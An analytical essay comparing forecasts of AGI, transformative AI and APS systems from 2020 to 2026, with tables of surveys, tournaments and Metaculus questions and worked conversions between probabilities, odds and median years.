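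A long time can pass between an AI capability first existing and its having measurable effects on the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and RAND staff checked, divides the arrival of AGI into three stages. First the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then products and workplaces use it widely, and finally it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. When American factories switched to electricity, two to four decades passed between early adoption and productivity gains across the sector. APS systems can become feasible before any of these stages.

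### Forecasts from 2020 to 2023

The figures for groups are medians. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, surveys people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Cotra appears twice because she followed her 2020 model with a personal forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

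| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | APS systems | 65% by 2070 | Feasibility |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | APS systems | 50% by 2030, 77% by 2070 | Feasibility |
| Twelve invited reviewers, 2021–2023 | APS systems | 70% by 2070 | Feasibility |
| Good Judgment panel, September 2022 | APS systems | 67.5% by 2070 | Feasibility |
| Good Judgment panel, May 2023 | APS systems | 80% by 2070 | Feasibility |
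| Good Judgment panel, May 2023 | AGI, probably on Beckstead's definition | 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070, 60% by 2100 | Existence |
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2052, over 65% by 2070 | Feasibility |
| Cotra's own view, August 2022 | Transformative AI | 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040, 60% by 2050 | Existence |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Easier AGI question | 50% by 2028 | Existence |
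| Metaculus, October 2022 | Harder AGI question | 50% by 2040 | Existence |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2060 | Existence |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2047 | Existence |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Feasibility |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | "Advanced AI", a set of tests | 50% by 2060 | Existence |
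| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | Nick Bostrom says AGI exists | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 | Existence |
| XPT superforecasters, winter 2022–23 | AGI, on nearly Beckstead's definition | 13% by 2070 | Existence, with its effects |
| XPT superforecasters, winter 2022–23 | World output grows over 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | Existence, with its effects |

For 2070, the forecasts about feasibility are mostly high and those about existence are mostly low, but this distinction, shown in the last column, does not explain all the differences. The question about occupations has the latest date in the table even though it is about feasibility. The original version, as Alexander quotes it in *Through a Glass Darkly*, is about when "machines could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment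 as well as capability. The question's wording doesn't require deployment, but the researchers who answered may have imagined it anyway. If so, what people picture when they read a question can matter more than whether it uses "could" or "will".

### One group's answers to four questions

The XPT best shows how much forecast dates depend on the milestone, because many of its forecasters answered several versions of the question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the details.

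In the tournament, "advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. This standard falls between those of the two Metaculus questions, whose medians were 2028 and 2040 when the tournament closed. The superforecasters' median was therefore at least twenty years later than the Metaculus users' medians.

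The forecasters also estimated the probability that Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about superintelligence, would say that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave 1 per cent by 2030, 21 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2100. A straight line between the last two gives about 42 per cent by 2070.

In a follow-up survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 13 per cent probability of AGI by 2070, on almost the same definition as Beckstead's, and the experts gave 25 per cent. For transformative AI, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15 per cent, the superforecasters gave 3.8 per cent and the experts 16 per cent. The superforecasters' probability for 2070 was therefore over 50, about 42, 13 or about 4 per cent, depending on the milestone.

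Some of these answers contradict one another. The same 78 superforecasters gave growth above 15 per cent a 3.8 per cent chance by 2070 but only a 3 per cent chance by 2100. About 26 per cent of them gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50 per cent chance, but about 38 per cent agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy and did not let forecasters work together, so its numbers probably deserve less weight than the tournament's.

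The Good Judgment panel probably used Beckstead's definition too. If so, two groups of superforecasters gave the same claim 13 and 40 per cent within about half a year of each other. GPT-4 was released between the two forecasts, and the Good Judgment panel had discussed the question as a team. Its members may instead have had something closer to Bostrom's judgement in mind, since their 40 per cent is close to the 42 per cent above.

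Samotsvety's forecasts are also hard to compare because the definition of AGI changed between them. In September 2022 its members gave a 32 per cent chance of AGI within twenty years, using the FTX definition. In January 2023 they gave 31 per cent by 2030, 63 per cent by 2050 and 81 per cent by 2100, but for a system that passes an adversarial Turing test against a strong human opponent. A system could do that without transforming the economy, so the new definition accounts for some of what 80,000 Hours treats as a considerable move towards earlier dates.

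### How Cotra, Metaculus and the surveys moved

Cotra's median for transformative AI went from about 2050 to about 2040 in two years. (Summaries of the 2020 model round its date differently, and Cold Takes' *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today* gives about 2055.) By Alexander's count, about one and a half of her four reasons for the change were that language models were more impressive than she had expected. Another one and a half were corrections to the model's inputs, such as the price of compute in 2020, which she had set too high. The remaining reason was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described the earlier bar as making economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

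Her change affected the later years much less. The 2020 model gave about 46 per cent by 2050, and her 2022 forecast gave 60. Those numbers aren't quite comparable, because the first is the probability that a project could afford the training run. Still, a median can move by a decade while the probability for a distant year changes only modestly, and the timelines premise is about a distant year.

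A commenter on her update calculated the yearly chances her numbers implied. If nobody had built transformative AI by 2036, the chance of it in the next four years would be 23 per cent, since (50 − 35)/(100 − 35) is 0.23. After 2040 her probability rises by only about one point a year. The commenter thought the yearly chance fell too steeply, because nobody can be sure when growth in compute will stall. Another commenter objected that the forecast ignored regulation, which might delay AI by twenty years, since governments can easily control chip factories. That objection bears more on whether such systems will be built than on whether building them will be feasible. A ban on building them could leave the timelines premise true, unless it also stopped people from making the chips or learning the methods.

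By 2026 Cotra was working at METR and making forecasts for single years. According to an automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, in January she gave a 5 per cent chance to AI outperforming the top human experts across the board by the end of the year, and a 10 per cent chance to near-full automation of AI research. Some weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she returned to her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She had at first thought the prediction clearly wrong, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous.

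Metaculus dates have moved much more erratically. The date for the easier AGI question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then rose by about fifteen years for no reason that Alexander could find. It fell again around April 2022, when Google published a paper on its PaLM language model. PaLM confirmed that language models keep improving as they get larger, though it used no fundamentally new method. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then barely moved the date. The median for the harder question was about 2070 in 2020, according to Sarma and colleagues, and 2040 in October 2022.

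Metaculus users have a good record on questions that resolve soon, though a weaker one on AI. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, in which Metaculus beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on an accuracy score overall, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. 80,000 Hours points out a bigger problem for anyone interested in APS systems: the harder question includes nothing about pursuing goals over long periods. A system could pass every test without showing the kind of planning Carlsmith had in mind.

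In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The date for automating every occupation was 2138, then 2164, then 2116. Grace regarded the two questions as different ways of asking the same thing, but between 2016 and 2022 the first date moved one year earlier and the second moved 26 years later. Small changes in these surveys are therefore probably not worth interpreting.

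The dates for both questions moved much earlier in 2023, and other evidence suggests that the 2022 dates were too late. Alexander checked the surveys' forecasts of 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. By 2023, the 2016 respondents had been too early on six and too late on six. The 2022 respondents had been too late on all nine that machines had achieved, including some achieved before the survey. Alexander suspects that people give a comfortable number of years, such as five for a problem that sounds moderately hard, whatever the current year is. Across the 32 milestones, the median date moved three years later between the two surveys. If researchers forecast partly by habit, their date for high-level machine intelligence reflects the evidence less than the size of the surveys suggests.

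### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to its expert panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happened, AGI would be a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same post gives a stricter version, in which the system has to beat top human performance.)

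| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | AI that outperforms top human experts | 5% by the end of 2026 | Existence |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | Harder AGI question | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Existence |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder AGI question | 50% by October 2032 | Existence |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Easier AGI question | 50% by August 2028 | Existence |
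| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Existence |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | Existence |

None of these rows is about APS systems. The APS forecasts in the first table all date from 2023 or earlier. The two most recent are the Good Judgment panel's, from May 2023, and Levinstein's, from July 2023.

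AGI forecasts have moved both earlier and later since then. In February 2026, the Metaculus dates were each two years later than they had been a year earlier. In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch compared the dates of researchers who had published at least two forecasts with roughly similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved them later, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and only one moved them earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did for an automated coder. The comparison included some people whose definitions fit only loosely, so it is better evidence of the direction of these changes than of their size.

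### Converting between formats

The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is easy to misread as an even chance of AGI by 2050. It applies only if the panel comes to agree that AGI exists before 2100, which has a probability of 80 per cent. The unconditional probability is

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, given AGI before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The same multiplication gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (50 divided by 80). That is halfway between the 50 per cent for 2050 and the 75 per cent for 2065, so the median is around 2057.

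These products are rough because each input is a median across people. The median of the products can differ from the product of the medians, as these three invented forecasters show:

| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28% |

The experts' published figures are 60 per cent for 2065 and 80 per cent for 2100, so their probability for 2070, the year that matters for the timelines premise, must be between 60 and 80 per cent. If the probability rises evenly from 2065 to 2100, it is 63 per cent in 2070. If it keeps rising until 2070 at its 2050 to 2065 pace, it is 67 per cent.

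A median alone leaves a much wider range. The Metaculus median of 2033 implies at least 50 per cent by 2070, but the probability could be 60 or 99 per cent. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had an even earlier median, 2030, but he gave only 77 per cent by 2070. Turning an early AGI date into a probability for 2070 requires knowing how much probability the forecast puts on the distant future or on "never", and most published forecasts leave that out.

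Converting a probability for 2070 into a median year also requires an assumption. If the chance of APS AI becoming feasible in a given year, provided it has not already, is constant from the date of the forecast, Carlsmith's 65 per cent implies a median of about 2053, and the Good Judgment panel's 80 per cent implies about 2043. If the cumulative probability rises by the same number of percentage points each year, the medians are about 2059 and 2052. Either assumption would put the panel's APS date close to the median AGI dates forecast in 2026, but the panel never gave a median year.

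### Superforecasters in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 the Good Judgment superforecasters gave AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2070 and a 60 per cent chance by 2100. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave 80 per cent by 2100, and the same multiplication as before gives 40 per cent by 2047. The date with a 40 per cent chance appears to have moved 23 years earlier in three years.

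Part of the difference in dates must come from the definitions. Beckstead's definition of AGI requires AI to transform the world about as much as cheap replacements for all human labour would. The 2026 version leaves out physical work, lets the system cost up to five times as much as a human, and requires no change in the economy. It is stricter in that the system must beat very good professionals in every non-physical occupation and most of the panel must agree. On balance it looks easier to meet, so people whose views hadn't changed would probably have given it an earlier date.

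The two groups also differ in membership and may have few people in common, although both come from the same pool of superforecasters. This could matter a lot, since the superforecasters in the XPT follow-up gave 13 per cent, 27 points less than the Good Judgment panel, on what was probably the same definition. The apparent change from 2023 to 2026 is no bigger than that. If the 2026 superforecasters' later dates are spread like the experts', they would give roughly 64 per cent for 2070, 24 points above the 2023 panel.

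The tournament's question about Bostrom is a fairer comparison, because both questions depend on whether a recognised judge says that AGI exists. Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters' probability rose from 21 per cent to at least 40 for AGI by 2050, and from 75 per cent to 80 for AGI by 2100. They seem to have become much more confident that AGI will come soon, but only slightly more confident that it will come this century.

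The strongest evidence that superforecasters changed their minds comes from people who answered the same question twice. In 2025 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. These rises are modest, and 11 per cent of the participants lowered their rating by more than a point.

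On these questions, the superforecasters have also gone from expecting later dates than the experts to expecting earlier ones. In 2022 they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, against 2030 for the experts.

### If the APS forecasts had moved as well

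A rough way to update the old APS numbers is to multiply their odds by the factor by which the odds of AGI have changed. Odds are better than percentage points for this because adding points can push a probability above 100 per cent. For AGI by 2100, moving from the Good Judgment panel's 60 per cent to the 2026 panel's 80 raises the odds from 1.5 to 4, a factor of about 2.7. Moving from the tournament's 75 per cent to 80 raises them from 3 to 4, a factor of about 1.3. Applying these factors to forecasts for 2070 gives:

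| APS forecast for 2070 | As published | Odds times 1.3 | Odds times 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 71% | 83% |
| Twelve reviewers, median | 70% | 76% | 86% |
| Good Judgment panel, May 2023 | 80% | 84% | 91% |

These are inferences about what people might say, and none of the forecasters has endorsed them. The factor depends on which AGI forecasts one compares. Using the change in Metaculus forecasts from early 2025 to early 2026, for example, would lower the APS numbers. The method also assumes that news about AGI changes people's views of APS systems by the same amount, which is doubtful. Carlsmith's main doubt was whether useful AI would plan flexibly, so faster progress on software tasks would change his estimate only to the extent that he thought it made such planning more likely. That progress might change nothing for Wallace, who believed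 that people would first have to understand an AI's goals.

The AGI forecasts also support a simpler inference that doesn't use the old APS numbers. A system that outperformed very good professionals in every non-physical occupation would surpass most scientists, engineers and strategists. It would not necessarily beat the best of them, as Carlsmith's threshold requires, but the remaining improvement needed would probably be small. If AGI in this sense almost guarantees that APS systems are feasible, the probability of feasible APS systems by 2070 should be close to or above the probability of AGI by then. That is at least about 60 per cent using the 2026 experts' forecasts, compared with only 40 per cent using the 2023 panel's. Carlsmith's 65 per cent is now only a little above this minimum, and someone who still gives the timelines premise 25 per cent has to disagree with the experts about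 AGI too, or explain how AGI could exist while APS systems were still not feasible.
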